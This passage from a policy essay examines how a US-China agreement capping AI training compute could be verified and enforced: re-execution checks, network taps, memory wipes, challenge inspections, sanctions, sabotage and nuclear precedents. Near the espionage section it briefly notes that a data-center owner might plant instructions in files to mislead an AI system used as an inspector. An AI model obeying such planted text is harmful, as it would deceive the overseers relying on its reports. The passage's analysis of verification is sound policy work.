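2. The inspectors receive the hashes. The owner keeps the data, along with a record of the job that each piece belongs to.
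3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random.
4. The owner supplies the matching data to an isolated room inside the facility. Computers there check it against the hashes and repeat the computation.
5. If everything matches, the computers report only that. If it doesn't, an investigation starts.

If an owner trained a model but declared the work as inference, rerunning the declared job wouldn't reproduce the data the owner had sent. The owner couldn't hide this by changing the record afterward, because the inspectors would already have the hashes.

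Honest work could also fail the test, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. One common 16-bit format can represent 2048 and 2050 but not 2049, so

$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.$$

Chips split long sums among many circuits, and a repeat that adds the parts in a different order can give a slightly different answer.

Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how inspectors could exactly reproduce inference done on Nvidia chips. The owner must record the type of chip, the model weights, the software, how the work was divided among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Of these, only the batch size changes during normal use. The software must also avoid operations whose order depends on chance timing. The inspectors don't need the same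 chips, because other hardware can imitate the rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small model, using an emulator not yet optimized for speed.

Training is harder to repeat. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) says that small numerical differences compound over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure produce different weights. Inspectors therefore can't check a finished model by repeating its whole training. They could instead repeat short segments, starting from weights the owner saved during training, which would give the differences much less time to grow. The paper proposes exact checks for the steps that allow them and other evidence for the training itself. No such checks exist yet for the largest runs.

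### How many checks inspectors need

If a share $f$ of the work segments is false and inspectors check $n$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n.$$

Suppose a facility with 100,000 H100s divides a month's record into segments of one chip-minute each. The owner secretly uses 1% of the chips for training and declares their work as inference. At half their 16-bit speed, those 1,000 chips would perform about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in the month, slightly more than MIRI's ceiling. If inspectors check 300 segments, their chance of catching the owner is

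$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

On equally fast hardware, repeating those 300 segments would take only five chip-hours, out of 72 million that the facility ran that month.

| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Cankaya notes that the number of checks needed to detect a run using a given share of a facility's computation doesn't grow with the size of the facility. But a treaty's ceiling is a fixed amount of computation, so a run at the ceiling is a smaller share of a larger total and takes more checks to detect. If inspectors drew a single sample from the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would be about 0.004% of a month's work, and they would need about 78,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching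 it. Those checks would still take only about 1,300 chip-hours, or two H100s running for most of the month.

The formula assumes that the owner commits to the record before learning which segments the inspectors will choose, and that every check of a false segment exposes it. If a check exposed a false segment only half the time, the chance of detection in the example would fall from 95% to 78%.

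Honest segments also have to pass every time. If technical errors made 0.1% of them fail, 3,000 checks would produce three false alarms on average, as many failures as at a facility where 0.1% of the work really was false. This is why exact repetition is so important. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which errors occur naturally, and agreeing on how to investigate the rest.

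### Work missing from the record

The most important assumption is that the record is complete, because a random check can't find a computation that was never recorded. Inspectors could compare the declared work with the power readings and require the owner to explain all the data that left the machines.

Inspectors could also test a machine's memory by filling it with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces, with a deadline too short to fetch them from elsewhere. If the machine returned every piece on time, its memory would have no room for anything else. The test would also erase any secret work in progress. Cankaya estimates that it would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its storage drives. Nobody has yet shown that the timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's.

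A secret training run spread over several groups of chips would also have to move large amounts of data between them. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to limit hidden channels, such as radio signals or signals on power lines, to under a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending one full set of gradients for a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 would take about 340 years.

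### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into checking the uses that an owner declares and making sure that there are no others. They then combine the technical methods with evidence from people, in six layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips log traces of their activity | States may not trust the supplier |
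| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, and re-execution checks the declared part | Needs separate trusted computers and unsolved technical work |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
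| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The report covers the use of thousands of chips over several months, so it doesn't show that the layers would work for much smaller clusters. RAND released it as a working paper before formal peer review.

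Baker and colleagues say that each layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance alone. If the layers were combined, each could be weaker. If each of the six had only a 50% chance of detecting a violation and they failed independently, together they would detect it 98% of the time. The true figure would be lower because the layers share some weaknesses. A small, loyal team would make both whistleblowing and interviews less effective, and a break-in at the trusted computers could affect both the taps and the sensors.

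The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to get around the other three until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

### Whose hardware each side has to trust

The first layer that Baker and colleagues describe relies heavily on the chip maker. But the taps and sensors are separate devices, so a state could use them without trusting Nvidia or Huawei, as long as both sides vetted the devices and the computers that analyze their data.

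*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, bases one of its schemes on this separation. Each data center would have narrow-purpose verification devices, and the states would create a joint data center whose hardware both had verified. The joint data center would analyze confidential records and release only the agreed results. The design does not rely on every AI chip in the world, but both sides would still have to be confident that nobody had tampered with the joint data center's computers.

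Cankaya doubts that rivals could ever have this confidence in complex processors. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The 2026 overview therefore proposes a system in which the two sides never have to trust the same digital part.

The isolated room would contain at least three small clusters from different suppliers. The owner would trust one, the inspectors another and a third party the last. All three would receive the same data and run the same check, and a result would leave the room only if all three produced it. The clusters could use ordinary AI chips for the heavy computation. A simple trusted computer would give the AI chip the inputs but withhold the result that the owner had claimed, so a sabotaged chip couldn't fake a match by copying that result.

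The network taps would use the same principle. The inspectors would rely on the device that produces the hashes, but the owner would receive a copy of everything the device sent and could recompute the hashes to confirm that it sent nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes such a tap for all the cables that carry information in or out of a cluster. Both sides would have to inspect only simple optical parts, such as fiber splitters, which can be just two strands of glass fused together.

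This system would need more equipment at each site than a single joint data center, but confidential records would never leave the building. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Taps on the cables connecting a data center to the outside world would be much cheaper. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates their upfront cost at below 0.01% of the data center's, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion site.

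Taps inside the data center are harder because the internal links carry far more data. For inference, inspectors could put a tap around each group of a few hundred chips, without tapping the links within the group. To supervise training, they would have to put taps around the whole training cluster or tap the fastest links. This is another reason a halt would be easier to supervise than Plan A's controlled advance.

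### What exists by late 2026

The individual parts are more advanced than the systems that would combine them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two organizations, Ulyssean and Amodo Design, have built prototype network taps for AI verification. Other industries already use ordinary taps. Deutsche Börse, for example, installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to record traffic on its stock exchange network. A treaty would also need filters that remove hidden signals from the traffic. The most advanced filter Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch. Nobody has built the simpler, hardwired version that a treaty would probably require.

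Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated room, because they would let an owner prove mathematically that a model produced a given output without revealing its weights. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a computation on 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 300 checks would occupy one chip for just under three days. That is a manageable amount of computing, but frontier models are much larger, and such proofs can't yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips.

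Lucid Computing plans to test a complete system on two servers with eight H100s each. The servers belong to a government-funded research institute in Europe and will be doing real work during the test. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model is loaded. The institute will plan attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be public even if the system fails. The project will last 18 months. Lucid says the result won't be good enough for a treaty, and that scaling up from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem.

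Most of what the three designs add is still only a proposal. None of their publications reports a working joint data center, or a room in which rivals' computers check one another's results. The think tank IFP recommends that an American consortium of government and industry coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center.

### One to two years or longer

Plan A relies on monitoring technology that would take one to two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten. Its author, Scott Alexander, has also recommended grants to organizations developing the technology. Harack and colleagues are more cautious. They think rules on data center computations cannot be verified today, but expect that they could be "within a few years" with serious effort, and they assume five years in their summary table.

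The least optimistic evidence comes from people building the technology. Amodo Design graded the 17 lines of engineering work that Plan A's approach to monitoring needs. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for that approach, four were active, seven were not on track and six had not started, with memory wipes uncertain. These counts total 18, so one item may appear twice, but most of the work was either not on track or not started. Lucid Computing adds that the parts not on track include physical security, the installation of taps and the security of the computers that repeat the work. Nobody had begun systematic attacks on the re-execution system. Friedman concludes that Plan A moves from immature prototypes to near-total monitoring of the world's AI compute in about three years.

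The estimates differ partly because "ready" can mean several things. One to two years is plausible for a working prototype, particularly if governments paid for it, since many of the parts are already on sale. That looks too short for equipment that has survived attacks by a hostile state and is installed at every large data center. Lucid expects to need 18 months just to build a system for 16 chips and test it against attacks. More money could speed up the engineering, but the attacks might reveal flaws that force designers to start over.

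A government that wanted an agreement sooner would have to rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence and simple limits on links. These might deter a large violation but would give much less assurance about a run near a low ceiling.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training look more like inference, because most of the computation goes into the model's attempts at a task rather than into adjusting its weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found a clear difference in traffic between ordinary training and inference, but they didn't test reinforcement learning, and they warn that link limits may not work against it.

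Re-execution is more promising because it checks a chip's output against an approved model. If the weights have changed, the answers won't match the approved model's. An owner could still try to hide some of these answers among ones from the approved model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that existing prototypes tolerate enough mismatches for a developer to work around them. Repeating the computation exactly would reduce that tolerance, but nobody has shown that this works for a frontier company's normal traffic.

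The same analysis suggests stronger measures that could probably slow developers by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. Owners could be required to account for more than 95% of their computation, or to wipe their chips' memory every few minutes so that a secretly updated model would disappear before they could use it. But the unaccounted-for 5% of a facility with 100,000 H100s could still perform $10^{24}$ FLOP in under five days. And if each wipe takes tens of minutes, as Cankaya estimates, wiping every few minutes is impossible for now.

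### Older chips and military facilities

Methods that use functions built into the chip won't work on much of the older hardware. Baker and colleagues say that states may have to replace chips that lack secure features, which would be expensive and take years. But technicians can add network taps, power meters and link limits to existing servers. A regime could start by fitting these devices to older chips and permitting only inference on those chips. It could allow training on newer chips once both sides accepted the evidence.

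Monitoring a military data center poses the same technical problem as monitoring a civilian one, but the owner has more to hide. Inspectors might be able to tell from the amount of traffic when an army was preparing an operation, even if they never saw any content. Cankaya's design would delay or group the messages to inspectors so that their timing carried no information. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, such as missile bases, where possible, so that inspectors don't see those sites when they visit to check chips.

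The use of AI in weapons is much harder to check, because a drone or missile carries its chips with it. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of work. They think political resistance would remain even with the best available methods. An agreement could monitor the data centers where a military trains its models, but would have little chance of checking how those models behave in the field.

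### Inspection as a cover for espionage

A state might agree to inspections mainly to learn a rival's secrets, since stolen model weights could be worth far more to it than proof that nobody broke the rules. Friedman argues that "trustless" verification is therefore a misleading name, because each side still has to trust the inspectors and the monitoring equipment, and trust the other government not to use inspections to gather intelligence.

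Nuclear arms control offers a partial solution. Cankaya describes CIVET, a system for measuring a warhead's radiation without revealing its design. A computer that both sides could inspect analyzed the measurements and released only a yes or no answer. The isolated room would apply the same approach to AI. Requests would enter through one-way links, and the owner would receive a copy of everything that came out. Inspection teams could include people from different backgrounds who monitored one another.

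Checking some rules, such as a ban on using a model for fraud, requires more judgment than comparing two numbers. Under one proposal, an AI system would read the private files and answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer reveals at most two bits of information, but the answers to many well-chosen questions could together reveal a secret, so the agreement would also have to limit the number of questions. The owner might also plant instructions in the files to mislead the AI system.

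Even error reports can leak information. A device that the inspectors control could report a fault on purpose, leaking one bit to them each time. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree in advance on an acceptable number of faults and investigate if faults exceed that number.

The isolated room needs stricter protection than the rest of the data center. A hidden channel of one kilobit per second would take about 250 years to send out a model with a trillion parameters at eight bits each. But a description of a valuable training method might fit on a page of 2,000 characters, which the same channel could send out in 16 seconds at eight bits per character.

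## Enforcing the rules and keeping states in the agreement

When monitors have good evidence that a state is cheating, its accusers still have to convince other governments and agree with them on a response. An agreement can fail at either step even if its monitoring works, as happened with North Korea's nuclear program.

### A member refuses to open a suspected site

Suppose a satellite image shows cooling towers beside a small building that a member state never declared, and an electrician who worked there tells a foreign embassy that it houses 10,000 H100s. This would be evidence of a possible breach, but not yet proof.

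Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any member may raise a concern with another state, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. The member that raised the concern can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection if the explanation isn't good enough, or without waiting for one.

Once the council approves, the host must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, other members may watch the building and search people and vehicles that leave it. Removing 10,000 H100s would mean carrying out 1,250 servers of about 130 kilograms each, which would be hard to miss. But three servers are enough to break the 16-chip limit, and removing them would be harder to detect because they fit in a van.

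Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. The coalition's technical body would keep lists of acceptable inspectors so that the accused state couldn't delay an inspection for weeks by rejecting one name after another. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state. Unless the council raised that limit, a state with 30 hidden sites would know that inspectors couldn't reach them all within a year.

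If the state takes all five days to reply and the council approves at once, inspectors arrive six days after the complaint. Running at half their 16-bit speed, the chips in the building could have performed $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by then, more than twice the draft's limit for training.

If the state refuses to let inspectors into the site, that is itself a breach, and proving it requires no secret evidence. But the refusal doesn't prove that there are chips inside. In 1998, American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of bargaining, American inspectors were allowed in and found empty tunnels.

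The Executive Council would judge the evidence and could then demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. The process could work well against a smaller country, but because the United States and China must both agree, China could block the inspection of a suspected site on its own territory and apparently also any finding that it had broken the rules.

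The draft partly makes up for this by letting each state act alone. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both the American and Chinese governments, and any member may take protective actions on "credible evidence", which the council reviews afterward. Refusing an inspection doesn't justify such actions, so the accusing state would still need the satellite image and the electrician's testimony. It wouldn't have to prove intent, because the draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

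*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives neither power a veto. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority can approve a challenge inspection. Inspections are even harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for inspections in both drafts, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes against them within 12 hours.

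These rules make an inspection easier to order, but a great power that lost the vote could still refuse to let inspectors in. They also don't ensure that any state will request an inspection, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. New START may be a better model for two equal powers. It allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each at declared bases, with no vote required. An AI agreement could extend such a quota to undeclared sites.

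### Five responses and their risks

| Response | Intended effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ending chip supply | The violator can't expand or replace its stock | Its existing chips keep running |
| Trade sanctions | Cheating becomes expensive | They work slowly and invite retaliation |
| Remote or physical shutdown | The chips stop | Hackers or a hostile government might use the switch |
| Sabotage | The project loses time without open conflict | The damage is temporary and could spread |
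| Force | The hardware is gone | War, and the model may survive elsewhere |

Cutting off the chip supply is the mildest and slowest penalty. If a tenth of a violator's remaining chips failed each year, 73% would still work after three years. China would lose even less because it makes its own chips.

Trade sanctions between great powers hurt both sides. After the United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. One obvious option was to resume China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, because the suspension of that ban was about to expire. The draft by Scher and colleagues also mentions appealing to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions.

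A shutdown would work much faster. Scher and colleagues discuss "mutual killswitches" that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. These switches could make a crisis more dangerous, because a government that planned to break the agreement might disable its rival's chips first and then race ahead with its own. Inspectors could instead disconnect power or network cables by hand, but only while the host still let them into the building.

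The best-known precedent for sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium, and the worm spread to computers in other countries.

The draft allows force only as a last resort. A state that used it would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and take no territory. Other members would agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression. That promise is probably the least reliable in the document, since a government whose data center had just been bombed would decide for itself whether the strike was justified.

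Bombing a country's facilities can also end the monitoring of them. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Iran then stopped cooperating with the IAEA, which could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage would restrain rivals even if they never signed an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, is now Meta's chief AI officer.

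Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state got close to superintelligence, other states would fear for their survival. That state might succeed and dominate them, or it might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. The other states would therefore attack the project before it finished. Because each government can foresee this, none should expect to try without being attacked. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

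A state would escalate gradually, from spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs, to open attacks on power plants or cooling systems, and finally to bombing data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a threat like this already deters states, since large data centers are hard to protect. To make this deterrence more stable, they want governments to explain how they would escalate, build data centers away from cities, and allow inspections so that no state mistakenly bombs a data center running an ordinary chatbot service.

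The most serious objection is that nobody knows when to attack. AI progress is gradual and happens mostly in software, so it gives no signal as clear as a missile launch. A rival could strike a harmless project, or wait so long for a clear sign that the project succeeds first.

Sabotage may also cause little delay. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they might lose only hours or days of work if a run is spoiled. After an attack, they could move to underground sites or spread the work over many smaller ones, which would make both monitoring and further attacks harder.

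It is also doubtful that a government would carry out the threat. Under MAIM, a state has to threaten to attack a nuclear power that hasn't attacked anyone, whereas in the Cold War each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Supporters can answer that a modest risk of losing a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars may be enough to deter the nuclear power, and that cyberattacks let the threatening state start small.

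These objections weaken MAIM more as a substitute for an agreement than as a fallback within one. An agreement would define which training runs are forbidden and let each side know where the other's chips were. MIRI's draft includes much the same threat, which it calls protective actions, but sets rules for it.

### States that stay outside

A deal between the United States and China would not last long without other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

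The draft agreement would usually deny non-members AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and would allow protective actions against them. It would encourage members to help spy on non-members, but not require it. The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website goes further and would let only members own or run AI chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence.

Enforcing the rule against countries that haven't signed the treaty has a weak legal basis, because a treaty normally can't bind them. Both drafts cite the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies to armed attacks, and training a model is not an armed attack. Two superpowers might enforce the rule anyway, but other governments would then have good reason to see it as giving a monopoly to the countries that already have the most chips.

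Scher and colleagues therefore also propose incentives to join. Members could buy monitored chips, use existing models and gain some security. They could also pool resources, so a country could benefit from AI without paying for its own program. Under Plan A, members would also share in the wealth from AI and host data centers. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, a common price in 2025, a data center with 100,000 H100s would take in up to $1.75 billion a year, which the host country could tax.

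The NPT similarly offered countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to build nuclear weapons. Nearly every country accepted, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built them. In 2008 the nuclear supplier countries exempted India from their main restriction, so it could buy reactors and fuel without signing the treaty. An AI agreement that made such exceptions for important countries would weaken everyone else's reason to join.

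American policy in late 2026 was moving away from such offers. President Trump said on November 20 that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centers abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he followed through, the United States could still offer other countries remote access to models, but not the data centers themselves or most of the tax revenue from them.

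### Withdrawal and the time left to react

A member could leave MIRI's agreement with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same wording and requires 90 days' notice. During the 12 months, the departing state would have to hand over or disable all its monitored clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the precedents they could readily find.

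A government that left because it wanted to build advanced AI would hardly give up its chips first. It would more likely expel the inspectors and start training at once. The other members could stop it only if

$$T_{\text{use}} > T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}},$$

where $T_{\text{use}}$ is the time the state needs to build something dangerous, and the terms on the right are the times the others need to notice, choose a response and carry it out. For a single training run of $C$ FLOP on $N$ H100s at half their 16-bit speed,

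$$T_{\text{use}} = \frac{C}{N \times 0.5 \times 10^{15} \times 86{,}400} \text{ days}.$$

| H100-equivalents seized | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 33 minutes | 12 days | 116 days |

A large data center could finish a training run at MIRI's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP before any government could react. For a run the size of the largest in late 2025, other states would have days to months to stop it. A state that seized a campus as big as Amazon's Project Rainier, with about 470,000 H100-equivalents, would need 25 days to complete a run of that size. Developing a superintelligence could take much longer, because nobody knows how much training it would require and the state would also have to develop the methods. Better algorithms would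 shorten the time needed.

Other governments would notice almost immediately if a state expelled inspectors, so $T_{\text{notice}}$ would be close to zero. Deciding how to respond would take much longer. After North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspected sites in 1993, it took 20 months to reach a deal with the United States. Governments would have to agree on their responses in advance to decide within 25 days.

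An agreement could also lengthen $T_{\text{use}}$. If the chips in a facility could exchange data only at the low speeds that inference needs, a state would have to rewire the building before it could train a model across them. Scher and colleagues also mention chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. The licenses would have to be short, because with 30 days left on them, 100,000 H100s could still perform $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a quarter of one of the largest training runs of late 2025. A week would be enough for about 6% of such a run.

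Their third option is to put important data centers in other countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. This would be effective if the host country dared to do it, but both the United States and China would have to trust the host.

### Four nuclear precedents

Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's nuclear material and reported no violations, because inspectors mostly visited sites Iraq had declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when a team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. Iraq's continued obstruction led to an American and British bombing campaign in 1998, and inspectors did not return for four years.

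The inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no sign that it had restarted its nuclear program. The American government had already decided that it had better evidence, and the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Their own search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and the inspectors turned out to have been right. A state accused of hiding chips might therefore doubt that opening its sites would protect it from attack.

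North Korea is the closest precedent for a refused inspection. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of plutonium samples contradicted the country's account of how much it had produced. The agency demanded a special inspection of two sites in February 1993, and within weeks North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, resumed its withdrawal in January 2003, claiming that only one day of the original notice period remained, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, and North Korea endured them rather than give up its weapons.

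The inspectors did their job in this case. The other governments knew about the violation for more than a decade but found every available response too dangerous or too weak.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. It allowed up to 24 days to settle disputes over access to suspected sites, which would be far too long for chips. The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits on its nuclear program, but Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. He could leave easily because the deal wasn't a treaty ratified by the Senate. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Verification therefore didn't keep the United States in the deal, and Iran learned that compliance might bring no lasting reward.

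The New START treaty limited American and Russian nuclear weapons from 2011. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. The United States declared Russia in violation, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States stopped sharing most of its own data in response. Both said they would respect the warhead limits until the treaty expired in February 2026. Withholding data was a mild penalty, but neither side had a stronger one that was worth the risk. An agreement on AI chips between the United States and China would face the same difficulty.

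Chips differ from nuclear material in ways that both help and hurt enforcement. AI chips fail or become obsolete within several years, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands, so cutting off the supply of chips eventually weakens a violator. Chips are also easier to count. But inspectors can find particles of uranium and plutonium years later with a cloth swab, while a computation leaves no trace once the owner wipes the memory. A finished model is even harder to deal with because it may fit on a hard drive, and anyone who has it can make copies before a strike.

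### Whether both powers would gain

The case for a deal is that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the United States and China equally, whoever built it. A simple calculation with invented values shows where people disagree. Give a government 100 points for winning the race, 0 for losing, 60 for a verified deal and −500 for a catastrophe. If it expects to win with probability $w$, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability $c$, racing is worth

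$$(1-c) \times 100w - 500c.$$

A Chinese government that gives itself a 30% chance of winning would prefer the deal at any level of risk, because racing is worth at most 30. An American government that gives itself a 70% chance would prefer the deal if $c$ is above 1.8%. If it also thought there was a 20% chance that China would cheat and win, the deal would be worth 48, and $c$ would have to exceed 3.9%. Scher and colleagues base their argument on a 10% risk of extinction, and a deal is clearly better at that level on these numbers, but someone who thinks the risk is far below 1% would keep racing.

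Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's comments in November 2026 support Friedman's objection that the United States is unlikely to give up its algorithms and its lead. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their agreement, but reply that a lead is worth little if the winner can't control what it builds.

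If China found the inspections as unwelcome as *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests, and gave the deal only 20 points, it would prefer to race unless $c$ was above about 1.9%. China's limited interest in the H200 also suggests that its government expects to catch up by itself. But Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, China could gain a lot from slowing its rival down.

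Some skeptics reject arms control in general. Colin Gray, founder of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals can agree on arms control only when they hardly need it, because the hostility that creates the need also prevents agreement. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972 while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. Those limits still left both countries with enormous arsenals, though, and an AI halt would require much more.

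### The US-China dialogue up to December 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed in September 2026 with what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the two governments' first AI dialogue.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments made the dialogue permanent and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, though the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". The next exchange was due in November.

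On November 10 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the incident channel but didn't say whether it was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

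Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI. The next day in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". WGCU reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win and had said at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

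The most specific result was an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement, which extends the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons to other uses of force. Bessent announced it in a television interview, and no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The governments also haven't defined what counts as a major operation.

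Neither Bessent's agenda nor any result announced by either government included monitoring chips or data centers. Chips came up as goods that Washington wanted to withhold. Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, though he noted that China would then make its own.

MIRI's draft describes a path from such talks to a full agreement, starting with joint declarations and then secure communication channels. The two governments have begun both steps. Next, they would have to exchange confidential lists of their data centers' locations and capacities every year, and notify each other before large training runs. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
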